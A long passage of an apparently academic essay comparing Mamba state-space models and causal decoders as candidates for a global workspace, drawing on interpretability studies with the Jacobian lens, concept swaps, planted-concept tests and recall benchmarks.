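Mamba's residual stream is narrower than its state. A Mamba-1 layer reads its 81,920 stored numbers out as 5,120, then compresses those to 2,560, the width of the residual stream shared by every layer. Pythia's residual stream has the same width at each position. So Mamba's fixed state limits what it can keep from the past, but it doesn't limit what is available at the current position any more tightly than a decoder of equal width does. This weakens the argument from capacity, especially since Wang and Reid's lens finds concepts in the residual stream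 as well as in the states.

Mamba also differs from a global workspace in what happens to rejected content. In global workspace theory, a specialist process can keep working on content that hasn't reached the workspace, and that content may enter a moment later. If a word fades from the state of every Mamba layer, the network has no other place to recover it from.

There is also little sign that the limit helps, as it did in Goyal and colleagues' bouncing-ball task. Lahoti and colleagues trained language models of 440 million parameters with state dimensions of 16, 32, 64 and 128, and found that prediction error fell as the state grew. Within that range, a smaller state traded accuracy for speed. But predicting text differs from coordinating modules, so the comparison can't rule out that a small state helps with coordination.

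### Copying and looking things up

Jelassi and colleagues proved that a fixed state must eventually fail at copying. Suppose a string has L symbols, each drawn at random from D possibilities, and the state can take |S| different values. Then

probability of a copying error > 1 − |S| / D^L

A state-space model with a 10-bit state has only 1,024 possible states, but three random letters can form 17,576 strings, so the model would miscopy them more than 94% of the time. A two-layer transformer can avoid this problem by matching the last few symbols it produced to their earlier occurrence in the text, then outputting the symbol that came next.

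To see what models learn in practice, Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers and Mamba models of about 160 million parameters to copy strings of random letters. With strings of up to 300 letters, the transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as the Mamba models. In another experiment, the training strings had at most 50 letters. Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost as soon as the test strings exceeded that length, but a transformer with a suitable position encoding stayed nearly perfect up to 1,000 letters.

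These experiments are better evidence about learning than about the state's capacity. A string of 300 random letters contains about 1,410 bits, which would fit into 45 numbers of 32 bits. Mamba had ample room in its state but did not learn to use it well.

Models trained on ordinary text show a similar gap. Jelassi and colleagues gave Pythia and Mamba models an invented phone book and asked for one person's number. Once the book had 70 or more entries, the smallest Pythia, with 410 million parameters, beat the largest Mamba, with 2.8 billion. When they asked the models to repeat passages of text, shuffling the words hurt both kinds of model, but it hurt Mamba more, and the largest Mamba got none of the shuffled 300-token passages right. This suggests compression, because ordinary sentences are more predictable than shuffled ones and take less room to store.

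Recall also matters for predicting ordinary text. *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) compared transformers with gated convolutions, a family of efficient models related to state-space models. Tokens that complete a word pair found earlier in the same text but rarely in training accounted for 82% of the average performance gap, though they made up only 6.4% of all tokens. An example is the surname of a character whose full name has already appeared. A transformer with 70 million parameters predicted these tokens better than a gated convolution with 1.4 billion.

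Arora and colleagues traced the gap to texts that require several recalls at different distances. In their test task, a model reads pairs such as A 4, B 3, C 6 and must then give the numbers for A, C and B in turn. Attention solved it with vectors of 64 numbers at every length they tried, from 64 to 512 tokens, while the gated convolutions needed vectors with at least as many numbers as the sequence had tokens. Gated convolutions combine positions using filters that stay the same whatever the text, a restriction that Mamba's selection removes. The main experiments did not include Mamba, so they are better evidence for why designers wanted selection than for what causes Mamba's own failures.

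### Losing the right things

A defender can reply that a workspace should lose most of what it receives. Someone who hears 70 names and phone numbers once won't be able to recall a particular number on request, and nobody concludes that the person lacks a workspace. A model that could repeat everything would be an odder candidate for having one. Jelassi and colleagues also note how little of a sequence people can memorise, but they conclude that models need a way to look back at the text.

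The reply is right that forgetting alone doesn't count against Mamba, but it doesn't count in Mamba's favour either, since a system can have limited capacity without being a workspace. A workspace has to keep what bears on the current task and drop the rest.

Two versions of a lookup task show the difference between selecting poorly and having no way to know what to select. In both, the model gets a string and a short key taken from it, and must output the symbols that followed the key. When Jelassi and colleagues put the key before the string, so that the layer could detect a match and ignore everything else, Mamba worked perfectly on strings much longer than those in training and outperformed some of the transformers. When they put the key after the string, Mamba did poorly beyond the training length. In that version any part of the string might matter, so no selection rule could pick the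 right part in advance.

This supports the defender more than the phone-book result suggests, because in the phone book the name also comes last. Mamba can discard the right things when the text has already established what is relevant. But the experiment involves only one item and one simple criterion. In the brain, selection also has to settle conflicts between several relevant things, and its outcome holds for every module, whereas Mamba's 64 layers may each drop something different.

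### What the recurrence can compute

A workspace is also supposed to carry a chain of steps, each starting from the result of the one before. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) proved in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that the recurrent state in S4 and Mamba is less suited to this than it appears.

The main example is to track five balls through a series of swaps, such as 1 with 3 and then 3 with 5, and report where ball 5 ends up. An ordinary recurrent network with one layer can solve this for any number of swaps by storing the current arrangement and updating it. S4 and Mamba can't with a fixed number of layers, assuming a widely held conjecture in complexity theory. The proof shows that they can solve only problems in TC⁰, a class that circuits of fixed depth can solve in parallel for inputs of any length. Transformers have the same limit.

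The reason lies in A_t, which in Mamba only scales each number in the state separately. Scaling by 0.5 and then by 0.9 gives the same result as the reverse, but swapping balls 1 and 2 and then 2 and 3 gives a different arrangement from making those swaps in the opposite order. Because the order of scaling doesn't matter, a computer can work out all the states of a layer in parallel.

Merrill and colleagues also trained models on sequences drawn from three sets of 60 operations and recorded how many layers each model needed to exceed 90% accuracy. Ordinary recurrent networks needed only one layer at every length. Where the order of operations mattered, transformers, S4 and Mamba all needed more layers as the sequences grew. Transformers needed at least as many layers as the state-space models, and often more, so Mamba had a practical advantage over transformers even though it shares their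 theoretical limit.

These results remove one argument for Mamba as a workspace, but they don't favour transformers. They also don't bear directly on whether the state guides selection. Merrill and colleagues built a variant of S4 in which each token supplies a full matrix that can rearrange the state. It solved the ball problem with one layer, even though its matrices still depended only on the input.

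### Mamba-3 and the return of attention

Mamba-3 fixes a simpler failure, in tracking a light switch that flips at every 1 in a sequence and stays as it is at every 0. A model could do this by reversing the sign of its state at every 1, but Mamba-2 can only shrink its state, because it multiplies it by a number between 0 and 1. Lahoti and colleagues let the state rotate as well, so that half a turn reverses its sign. On a scale where guessing scores about zero, Mamba-3 scored 100 on the switch problem and Mamba-2 scored 0.9. On arithmetic with brackets, they scored 87.75 and 0.88. Rotations of this kind still give the same result in any order, so the change doesn't by itself solve the five-ball problem.

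Recall improved less evenly. Lahoti and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters and tested them on texts of 2,048 tokens. When the task was to retrieve a fact hidden in a long text, Mamba-3 succeeded 95.4% of the time and Mamba-2 53.8%. But on SWDE and FDA, which test the extraction of details from loosely structured documents, Mamba-3 scored 28.5 and 23.4, a little below Mamba-2 and far below a transformer's 48.9 and 58.4. Mamba-3 still averaged higher than the transformer on general language tests, 56.4 to 55.4.

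Designers have mostly dealt with this by putting some attention back. Lahoti and colleagues built a hybrid with five Mamba-3 layers for every attention layer, and its scores on the two extraction tests rose to 58.5 and 65.9, above the transformer's. Arora and colleagues had already found that adding three attention layers made a gated convolution model of about 350 million parameters outperform a transformer of similar size. When they restricted the attention to tokens that had occurred earlier in the text, the hybrid still nearly matched the transformer. Restricting it to random tokens made the model worse than having no attention. The added layers were therefore useful mainly for recall.

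Hybrids are now common among large models. Lahoti and colleagues list several from 2025, and Wang and Reid studied NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5, which combines attention with Mamba-2 layers. Their success weakens the case for the state as a workspace. That case assumed that everything from the past had to fit into the state, but each attention layer in a hybrid keeps a cache that grows with the text.

A defender could treat the cache as long-term memory, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini list among the modules that a workspace serves. People can also look back at a page they haven't memorised. But the analogy holds only if what the model looks up must enter the shared state before other processes can use it. In a hybrid, an attention layer adds what it retrieves directly to the residual stream, where later layers can use it even if no recurrent state takes it in.

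## The case for causal decoders: a common format and a stream of generated text

Causal decoders lack both an encoder's open access between positions and a fixed-size state like Mamba's. The case for them rests on what researchers have found inside trained models. In a July 2026 study of Anthropic's Claude models, Gurnee and colleagues found a small set of concepts that a model can report, bring to mind when told to, and reason with, while most of its processing goes on without them. Researchers have tested encoders and state-space models for these abilities far less thoroughly. Decoders also generate text one token at a time, and each token becomes input to the next step, so a conclusion the model has written stays available to all later steps.

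If having a workspace means performing a workspace's functions, the evidence is strongest for causal decoders, despite the restrictions of the causal mask. This is partly because researchers have studied decoders more, and an equally large study of another architecture might find evidence just as strong.

### What the causal mask rules out

The causal mask stops later words from changing the vectors at earlier positions. The only vector that every position can read is the one at the first word, and it contains nothing about the rest of the text. So a decoder has no single vector that all its positions could use to share information.

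A decoder's key-value cache keeps every past position, so no content has to leave, and the decoder as a whole has no more of a bottleneck than an encoder. But a word that gets almost no attention at one position stays available to later positions, unlike a word that fades from Mamba's states. This is closer to how the theory treats content that doesn't enter the workspace.

The last position is a better place to look for a bottleneck. A decoder computes its next token from that position's final vector alone, so information elsewhere in the text can affect the next token only if it reaches that vector, and some of it may not. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, the network represents 999 of them as 1 and the other as 0, and the last position takes a plain average. The result is 0.999, compared with 1 for a text with no zero in it. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models,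 0.999 rounds to 1, so the last position holds the same value for both texts. Barbero and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, proved that certain different texts can produce arbitrarily similar vectors at a decoder's last position, and linked this to mistakes in counting and copying.

A plain average in an encoder would lose the zero too. The mask also gives early words more routes to the last position than late words. In two layers, "The" can reach the position of "muddy" by four routes, because any of the four positions can pass it on, while "bank" has three routes, "was" has two and "muddy" has one. In an encoder, every word would have four. More routes don't guarantee more influence, since trained networks attend selectively and the residual connection preserves each position's own content.

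The loss is also less final than in Mamba, because the cache still holds the original vectors and a sharper query may recover what an average blurred. Jelassi and colleagues' copying results show that trained transformers can look things up precisely. The last position has a different problem as a candidate for a single workspace, because every new token creates another last position.

### How the Jacobian lens works

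To find out what a vector in the middle of the network represents, Gurnee and colleagues measure what it disposes the model to say. They start with the residual stream h at layer ℓ and position t. A tiny change to one of its numbers will move the numbers in the final layer's vector, both at position t and at every later position t′. The rates at which they move, for every pair of numbers, form a table called a Jacobian matrix. The next step is to average these matrices over starting positions, over later positions and over 1,000 prompts resembling the model's training text:

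J_ℓ = average over t, t′ ≥ t and prompts of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Each layer gets one such matrix. To read an activation, they multiply it by the layer's matrix and turn the result into scores for tokens, as the model does after its last layer:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here norm is the network's usual rescaling, and W_U is the fixed matrix that gives each vocabulary token a score. The highest-scoring tokens are those the activation tends, on average, to make the model output, now or later.

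The averaging separates a general readiness to say something from effects specific to one sentence. Suppose a small push in one direction raises the score for "spider" by 0.3 in each of three prompts. A push in another direction raises it by 0.8 in one prompt and lowers it by 0.4 in the other two, which averages to zero. The lens picks up the first direction and misses the second, even though the second raises the score more in one prompt.

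At each layer, every token in the vocabulary has its own direction, called its J-lens vector. An activation's J-space component is the closest approximation to it that a sum of a few of these vectors, usually no more than 25, can give with positive weights.

### What the J-space does

Gurnee and colleagues looked for five properties of a workspace. A model should be able to report the workspace's contents, control them when told to, reason with them, use the same content for many purposes, and do routine work without them.

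The main method is to swap one concept for another and see what changes. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to think of a sport and then name it, "soccer" appeared in the J-space just before the answer. Replacing the soccer vector with the one for rugby made the model answer "rugby". Another prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared in the J-space, though in neither the prompt nor the answer, and swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the intended new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

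The model's control over its J-space was less complete. When it was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" appeared in its J-space partway through the word "crookedly". When it was told to ignore a topic, that topic appeared less often than when it was told to think about it, but more often than when nobody had mentioned it.

Much more of a concept's representation lies outside the J-space than inside it. Gurnee and colleagues therefore built representations of concepts without using the lens, split each into these two parts, and swapped the parts separately.

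| Swap | Share of the variance | Naming a chosen item: target among the top five outputs | Two-step question: target answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part inside the J-space | about 6–15% | 59% | 61% |
| Part outside the J-space | the rest | 5% | 28% |

When they also held the relevant J-space contents at their original values, the 28% fell to 6%. So the larger part had most of its effect by changing the J-space further on. This is probably the strongest evidence that the J-space does some of the reasoning, because holding it fixed wouldn't cause this drop if it only recorded decisions made elsewhere.

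To test whether the same representation serves many uses, they replaced the lens vector for France with the one for China in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent. The model gave the right answer for China each time. Across a wider range of countries, months, animals and number words, only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, rising to 101 at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. The lens may have the wrong vectors for small numbers, or the model may do some of its arithmetic elsewhere.

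The test of routine work used Spanish passages, each followed by a question. The researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the positions of the question. The model then answered "French" when asked what language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected inserted French sentences. The results were similar across eight passages.

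The swap left the J-space unchanged at the passage's positions, so the model might have kept writing Spanish by reading it there. A similar experiment with line lengths avoids this problem by changing the J-space at every position. When the model had to report how many characters a line contained, a swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. When it only had to continue the text and break the lines in the right place, no numbers appeared in the J-space and the same swap had no effect.

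Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest J-space vectors at each position over a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. In the heaviest version, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Performance barely fell on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage, but summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than an intact Haiku 4.5's.

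### Capacity, competition and sudden commitment

The J-space is small by several measures. It functions only in the middle of the network, from about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers. At a typical position in one of these layers, about 25 J-lens vectors are active, and together they account for less than 10% of the variation in the activations.

Twenty-five vectors represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. When the model read a list of unrelated words, the J-space held only about six of the words read so far at any comma, and only one or two at any single layer. When the list was 80 animals, almost all of them appeared in the J-space within the first few words, including animals the model hadn't read yet. The model seems to have been representing the category through its members. When colors followed, a single color word pushed most of the animals out.

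The model also struggled to solve a problem with several steps while holding an unrelated concept, although it could hold two concepts at the same position. Dehaene and Naccache, who had suggested looking for this kind of interference, describe the loss in performance as moderate. They regard it as a sign of limited capacity but aren't sure that the limits resemble those of a human workspace.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether content enters the J-space suddenly. In the brain, a stimulus near the threshold of awareness tends either to fade or to set off widespread activity, with little in between, a pattern called ignition. To look for something similar in the model, they took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" and gave the final word an input vector that blended two countries, say 60% one and 40% the other. Early layers kept roughly the same proportions. From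 about 38% of the way through the model, where the J-space starts to carry meaningful content, the activation settled near one country or the other, and it switched abruptly as the mixture passed a threshold.

This experiment measured the vector at only one position. Attention can carry the mixture from an early layer, before it has settled, to a later position, where it could in principle settle the other way. If there is a single workspace, the mixture should settle the same way at every position. Repeating the measurement at several later positions would show whether it does.

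### A second model

Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's researchers working on Anthropic's models. Neel Nanda, who leads a language-model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, and two collaborators tried the lens on the open-weights model Qwen 3.6 27B. He reports that they replicated the core claims, though the individual results were mixed.

Swapping concepts changed Qwen's reports in the expected direction, but only weakly. Instructions to think about something had a moderate effect. Tests with typing errors and questions in several languages worked well. The middle layers looked less uniform than in Claude and seemed to contain two or three overlapping bands. Tests of planned rhymes and arithmetic failed, possibly because the replication had mistakes or because Qwen is a weaker model.

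The two-step questions gave the most ambiguous results. Swapping the middle step changed the answers, but swapping the final answer directly always worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and that pairs such as France and Paris were too closely related in the model's representations. If so, swapping France might have worked because it also swapped part of the representation of Paris. In Claude, the middle-step swap took effect earlier in the network than the answer swap, which is evidence against this explanation for that model.

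Nanda is convinced that models have a working memory for intermediate results and that the lens gives partial access to it. He takes no firm position on whether this memory resembles a global workspace. His results make it less likely that the J-space is unique to Claude, but they provide no evidence on whether a causal mask is needed to produce one.

### One format at many positions

Nanda's explanation of why a J-space should exist also shows how a network could have a common format without a common store. Take the text "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At the position of "Jordan", the model recognises the name and retrieves much of its information about him, including basketball and Chicago, before later words determine which fact is needed. Attention at "of" then retrieves "basketball" from that position. Many processes can produce the concept of basketball and many can use it, so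 it's efficient to encode it the same way everywhere. But the fact stays at the "Jordan" position until attention at a later position retrieves it.

The lens is well suited to finding a common format but not a shared store. It uses one matrix J_ℓ for all positions in a layer, so it favours directions that have similar effects at every position. Finding such directions was a discovery, since a network could have encoded basketball differently at different positions. But the lens could find them just as easily if each position kept a separate store in the same format.

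Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a short account of the same research, argues for more sharing than this, on the grounds that if Claude kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, replacing France with China would have changed at most one of the answers. This counts against separate formats for capitals, languages and continents, but not against separate copies in the same format, because the researchers made the swap at every position and would have changed all the copies together.

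The Spanish experiment suggests that copies can disagree when someone intervenes. The passage came before the question, so the causal mask guarantees that changes at the question's positions didn't affect the passage's positions. Any "Spanish" in the J-space at the passage's positions therefore stayed there while the question's positions held "French", and the model's answer followed the question's positions. A single store could not have held both versions in this way. This is an inference from the set-up, and the experiment doesn't show whether copies disagree in normal use.

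The capacity limit is also local to each token position. Gurnee and colleagues describe a "per-token-position workspace" that holds tens of concepts, and contrast its limits with the model's almost unrestricted access to the past. At 25 active vectors per position, a text of 1,000 tokens could hold 25,000 at one layer, though many would be repeats.

However, the positions are far from isolated. Gurnee and colleagues looked for attention heads (the parallel units that do the reading in each attention layer) that are especially good at copying J-space content from one position to another. Switching off the top 1% of these heads in the workspace layers changed the next-token prediction at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% when they switched off the same number of random heads. The J-space changed more. At the worst-affected layers, 67% of its top 25 words remained, compared with 86% when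 random heads were off.

The same heads also mattered for reports about earlier positions. The researchers told the model that somebody might have planted a thought in it, and added the vector for a concept such as lightning throughout the user's message. At a typical strength, the model named the concept 54% of the time. Turning off the broadcast heads cut this to 9%, while turning off random heads did not lower it. This is the best evidence that J-space content at some positions reaches others. But the planted concept had a strong effect only where the model was about to name it, and did not make the word "lightning" appear earlier in the reply. The content seems to have stayed at the user's message until the model needed it for the reply, much as "basketball" stays at "Jordan".

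J-space contents also persist from one position to the next. In the middle layers, the leading concept tends to stay the same over neighbouring tokens, and when a text lists words from one category, that category stays active until a new one begins. Each position may pass its contents on to the next, or each may compute similar contents from the same earlier text. Changing the J-space at a single position and checking whether the next few positions change too would help distinguish these explanations.

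### What the commentators make of it

Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long accept that the J-space contains privileged representations, but they aren't yet convinced that these form one stream. They worry that the lens may have partly guaranteed the result, because it selects vectors for their influence on what the model will say. Those vectors might all be influential even if they worked through unrelated mechanisms.

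They also have reservations about the evidence for a stream. The capacity limit may be partly an artefact, because the lens can detect only concepts that fit into one token and may miss others that are active at the same time. Scores for the broadcast heads are averages, so each head might carry only a fragment of the J-space or copy it imperfectly. Nobody knows what determines whether a representation enters the J-space, so it is unclear whether selection depends on the current contents.

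The best evidence that it does comes from mental arithmetic. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21 appeared in the J-space about 71% of the way through the layers, 42 a little later and 49 near the end. Butlin and his co-authors agree that earlier contents shape later ones here, but point out that this doesn't show the contents act together as a whole. The sequence also unfolded across layers at one position, so it's evidence about unity within a forward pass. Their question about whether experience is separate or integrated across successive passes remains open, and answering it wouldn't automatically settle how many workspaces there are.

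Dehaene and Naccache are more favourable and call the discovery a landmark, partly because the J-space emerged in training without anyone designing it. It has no units of its own and consists of directions in the same vectors that carry everything else, but they regard this as an implementation detail. They also allow that its many active words may be facets of one state of mind, which would make its capacity much closer to that of a human workspace.

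They do count the lack of self-sustaining activity as a key difference from the brain, but they offer two partial substitutes. Successive layers can stand in for successive moments of processing, and successive tokens link the current contents of the J-space to earlier and later ones. The second suggestion bears on whether a workspace lasts. In a preliminary test that they inspired, the first word of a sequence determined the last, so that "violin" at the start always meant "river" at the end, with a varying number of distracting words in between. Removing the J-space made the model worse at completing the sequence when there was a gap, but not when the two words were adjacent. The J-space therefore seems to help connect distant positions, but it could do so through a lasting state or through a single targeted look back at the earlier position.

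### Generated text as a workspace

A decoder's generated text has some features that its internal vectors lack. At each step, the decoder selects one token from thousands of competing candidates. With a vocabulary of 50,000, that choice carries at most 16 bits of information, whereas a vector of 2,560 16-bit numbers takes 40,960 bits to store. Every later position can read the same selected token, which stays in the text.

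Writing also overcomes a limit on what attention can retrieve. A layer can read only what lower layers computed at earlier positions. If a model computes 42 near the top of the stack, the lower layers at the next position can't use that result. Once the model has written "42", the number enters at the bottom layer and every layer can use it. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that writing tokens and reading them back may be one way a model uses its workspace, since it allows any number of further steps, though it severely limits what passes between them. Consistent with this, removing the J-space reduced performance on school-level maths problems much less when the model wrote out its working than when it had to answer directly.

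This argument favours causal decoders and state-space models over encoders, which don't generate text. It gives no reason to prefer decoders to state-space models, because Mamba generates text in the same way as decoders.

The written text isn't a true bottleneck either, because later positions in a decoder can attend to the cached vectors behind a token as well as the token itself, just as words in an encoder can attend to each other without going through CLS. When the model copied the sentence about the painting while following the instruction to think of citrus fruits, the copied text didn't mention fruit. For "orange" to appear in its J-space again at a later word, the model had to retrieve it through the cache or compute it again from the instruction. The J-space and the text can therefore hold different content at the same time, so anyone who counts both as workspaces has to explain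 why they form a single workspace.

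## Whether a shared format is enough or a shared store is needed

A causal decoder encodes a concept in much the same way at every position, but each position has its own vector. Mamba, a state-space model, has fixed-size states that every later word draws on. Causal decoders therefore qualify as a single workspace if a shared format is enough, but state-space models fit better if the workspace has to be a single store.

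The most direct evidence is a September 2026 study in which Wang and Reid applied the Jacobian lens to Mamba's recurrent states and its residual stream. They found concepts in both, but at a given moment some appeared in only one. This makes it harder to call the state Mamba's single workspace.

### What a format and a store each leave out

Nanda compares a consistent direction for each concept to well-organised code, whose parts exchange data through agreed interfaces. It hardly matters which direction represents basketball, as long as every circuit that produces or uses the concept uses the same one. He expects an exception where only one circuit reads another's output, because those two can use a private format. If he is right, the common format identifies content that many processes can use, which is close to the theory's description of a workspace.

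A shared format doesn't determine how many workspaces there are. When a company runs the same decoder for two customers at once, both copies encode basketball in the same direction, but nothing in one conversation can reach the other, so nobody would call them one workspace. The format view therefore also needs routes between the places that use the format. A decoder has such routes within a conversation, since all past tokens are, in Dehaene and Naccache's words, "equally and jointly available" to attention, though the routes run only from earlier positions to later ones.

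The store view can also be too strict. In Dehaene and Naccache's neuronal version of the theory, the workspace is a network of neurons with long-range connections across much of the brain, so it has no single location either. It counts as a single workspace because the network settles on one representation and shares it with every receiving process.

This suggests a test, which is to change a piece of content once and see which later processes read the changed version. All of them will if there is a single store, but if there are many copies in a common format, only the processes that read the changed copy will be affected. Both the test and the two-customer example are inferences from the theory, not published arguments.

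### Applying the lens to a state

The Jacobian lens reads a vector by its average effect on the network's final layer. Wang and Reid measure the same effect for the state s at layer ℓ and token t:

J_ℓ = average over t and prompts of ∂Z / ∂s_ℓ,t

Here Z is the sum of the final layer's vectors over the positions in the passage. Only the current and later ones contribute, because a state can't affect earlier positions.

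A state can influence those vectors by two paths. It contributes to its layer's output at the current token, and part of it survives into the next state, which contributes to later outputs. Suppose a state is a single number, half of it survives each step, and each unit of state adds 1 to the final result through the current token's output. With three tokens, a unit of state adds a total of 1 at the last token, 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 at the second, and 1 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75 at the first. Wang and Reid's full-path lens includes both paths. Their readout-only lens omits the second path, so it would give 1 at all three tokens.

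The lenses for the state and the residual stream both map their inputs into the coordinates of the final layer, where the model's vocabulary matrix turns the result into a ranked list of words. A Mamba-2 layer's state has about 256 times as many numbers as the residual stream at one position, but the mapped vectors have the same number of entries, so Wang and Reid can add them. The vector with the larger norm dominates a plain sum, whereas for a normalised sum they first scale both vectors to norm one.

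Wang and Reid fitted the lenses on 1,000 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens, without specifying which concepts to look for. The main models were Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and two variants of Mamba-3, with 1.5 to 2.8 billion parameters. For comparison, they included Pythia-2.8B, a causal decoder, and Nemotron 3.5, a hybrid. For some measurements, they also quote figures for the decoder Qwen 3.6 27B from their earlier study, *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026).

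### Recovering intermediate concepts

The recovery test uses 551 prompts in six families: multihop questions (which take more than one step), mapping between languages, order of operations in arithmetic, poetry, association and typing errors. Each prompt has at least one known intermediate concept, such as the 21 in (4 + 17) × 2 + 7.

For each concept, Wang and Reid take the best rank it reaches in the lens's word list at any layer. They define the recovery score as an area under a curve, but for one concept with rank r up to 100, it is about 1 − log₁₀(r)/2. Rank 1 scores 1, rank 10 scores 0.5, and rank 100 or worse scores 0. The score measures whether the lens can find the concept, regardless of whether the model answers correctly.

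| Task family | Mamba-2 residual stream | Mamba-2 state | Both, normalised | Both, state scrambled | Pythia residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multihop | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 | 0.431 | 0.470 |
| Multilingual | 0.362 | 0.615 | 0.647 | 0.312 | 0.324 |
| Order of operations | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 | 0.515 | 0.736 |
| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.114 | 0.092 | 0.063 |
| Association | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 | 0.117 | 0.008 |
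| Typing errors | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 | 0.350 | 0.377 |

In Mamba-2, the state alone beat the residual stream in every family, and the two together beat either alone in five. In the other Mamba models, the state beat the residual stream in four or five families, and a plain sum beat the residual stream in at least five.

For the control in the scrambled column, Wang and Reid shuffled the state's numbers before reading them, which destroys their meaning but keeps their quantity. For multihop questions, adding a scrambled state made the reading worse, so the real state's contribution there comes from its content. For poetry, a scrambled state helped nearly as much as the real one, so most of that gain may be an artefact.

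Even a real gain from combining the two doesn't prove that they hold different content. Two noisy thermometers in the same room give a better estimate together than either alone, though both measure the same temperature. Showing that the state and the residual stream differ in content requires cases where a concept is clearly visible in one and missing from the other.

### Seattle and May

In one such case, the prompt is an unfinished sentence about what lies across the northern border of the US state that has the Space Needle. Both lenses detect Seattle in Mamba-2 at the end of "Needle". The state lens at layer 28 ranks Seattle first at every token from there to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, Seattle falls out of the top 100 at every layer during "its northern border", then returns to first place at the last token, in a layer above layer 28.

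One would expect a store to behave this way, since the content remains while the current words concern something else. But the model may not use that content. The answer is the state of Washington, which a model could reach from the Space Needle without going through Seattle.

A network can also keep a concept readable by recomputing it instead of storing it. Wang and Reid found that Huginn, a transformer that runs the same few layers repeatedly, kept recomputing concepts from the input. Mamba doesn't reread earlier words, but the states in its lower layers could keep supplying Seattle to layer 28. The trace doesn't show whether this happens or a single state holds the concept.

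The pattern reverses when Mamba-2 is asked for the number of the month whose birthstone is emerald. It correctly answers 5, and "May" becomes prominent in the residual stream near the end of the prompt, but "May" never enters the state lens's top 100 at any layer. If Mamba's states were the single workspace, a concept that the model works out and then uses should pass through them. The concept of May apparently didn't, unless it was there in a form the lens can't read.

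Both cases make sense if the state carries content from word to word and the residual stream carries what the model is using now. The model had to keep Seattle for several words, but it needed May only at the end. However, Wang and Reid selected both prompts as illustrations and give no figures for how common either pattern is.

### Counting words in a list

They also tested persistence with lists of 80 words, 20 from each of four categories, such as countries and surnames. As the model read a list, they counted how many of the words it had read so far appeared in the lens's top five at any layer, and averaged the counts over the last quarter of the list. They didn't ask the model to recall the words, so the result shows only what the lens can read.

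The states held 7.5 words in Mamba-1, 6.7 in Mamba-2 and 5.9 in Mamba-3. The residual streams of the two causal decoders held fewer, with 2.1 in Pythia and 0.7 in Qwen. On one list, the Mamba-3 state held 6, 6, 5 and 9 words after 20, 40, 60 and 80 words of input. The list grew fourfold while the count rose by half, which fits a store of limited capacity.

But these figures don't describe a single state. An average of 7.5 words must combine readings from at least two layers, because a top-five list holds only five. The counts also rose with more layers, from 0.3 with a small selection of layers to 7.5 with 63 for Mamba-1, and from 3.1 with 23 layers to 6.7 with 63 for Mamba-2. We'd expect this if different layers held different words, although the smaller selections may just have left out the most informative layers.

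The recovery scores have the same weakness, because they take each concept's best rank over 63 layers. If the state in layer 10 held only "France" and the state in layer 40 held only "violin", both concepts would get a perfect score even though no single state held both. To support the claim that Mamba has one store, Wang and Reid would have to report how much the best single layer recovers. That layer might still recover a lot, since a state can hold more than its top five words. Using a different method, which breaks each reading into as many as 25 words, they counted 18.7 words in Mamba-1 and 18.6 in Mamba-2, but again over all the layers.

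### Editing the states

A concept can be readable in a state and still have no effect on what the model does. Wang and Reid tested for such effects in Mamba-2, whose states gave the clearest readings. They removed up to ten of the strongest lens directions from each state in the middle half of the network, at every position. The model still correctly answered all 37 questions it had answered correctly before. In Claude, a comparable removal from the residual stream had reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero. Ten directions are very few in a state with hundreds of thousands of numbers, so other copies of the same content may have survived. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that Mamba-2's reasoning depends on the readable content of its states.

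Adding content had a clearer effect in some models. Wang and Reid gave each model a version of the planted-thought test that Claude had taken, with the reply already written up to the point where the model had to name the thought. When they planted a word in the states, Mamba-3 ranked that word first in 49 of 101 trials and Nemotron in 93 of 99. Adding the word to the residual stream instead worked in only 6 trials for Mamba-3 and none for Nemotron. So in these two models, content in the states can reach the output.

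The older Mambas mostly failed the test, with Mamba-1 scoring 0 of 99 and Mamba-2 scoring 4 of 99. Pythia scored 2 of 99 and Qwen 0 of 101, but their low scores are probably not due to their being transformers, since Gurnee and colleagues got Claude, also a transformer, to name planted concepts more than half the time.

Replacing one concept with another takes more care. The usual swap exchanges the strengths of the old and new concepts, which backfires if the new one is already stronger. Strengths of 1 and 3, for instance, become 3 and 1. Wang and Reid therefore propose sign-guarded steering, which always pushes from the old concept towards the new one:

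new x = x + |x · a| (b − a)

Here x is the state or residual vector, and a and b are the directions of the old and new concepts, each of length one. In the test, the model had to name a member of a category, such as a country, and an edit succeeded if the new concept was among the model's top five next words. The new method raised successes in Mamba-2 from 114 to 333 out of 335 when both the state and the residual stream were edited, and from 1 to 258 when only the state was. The two methods make changes of different sizes, so these results don't show that the new one is more effective for the same amount of change.

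### When two edits are worse than one

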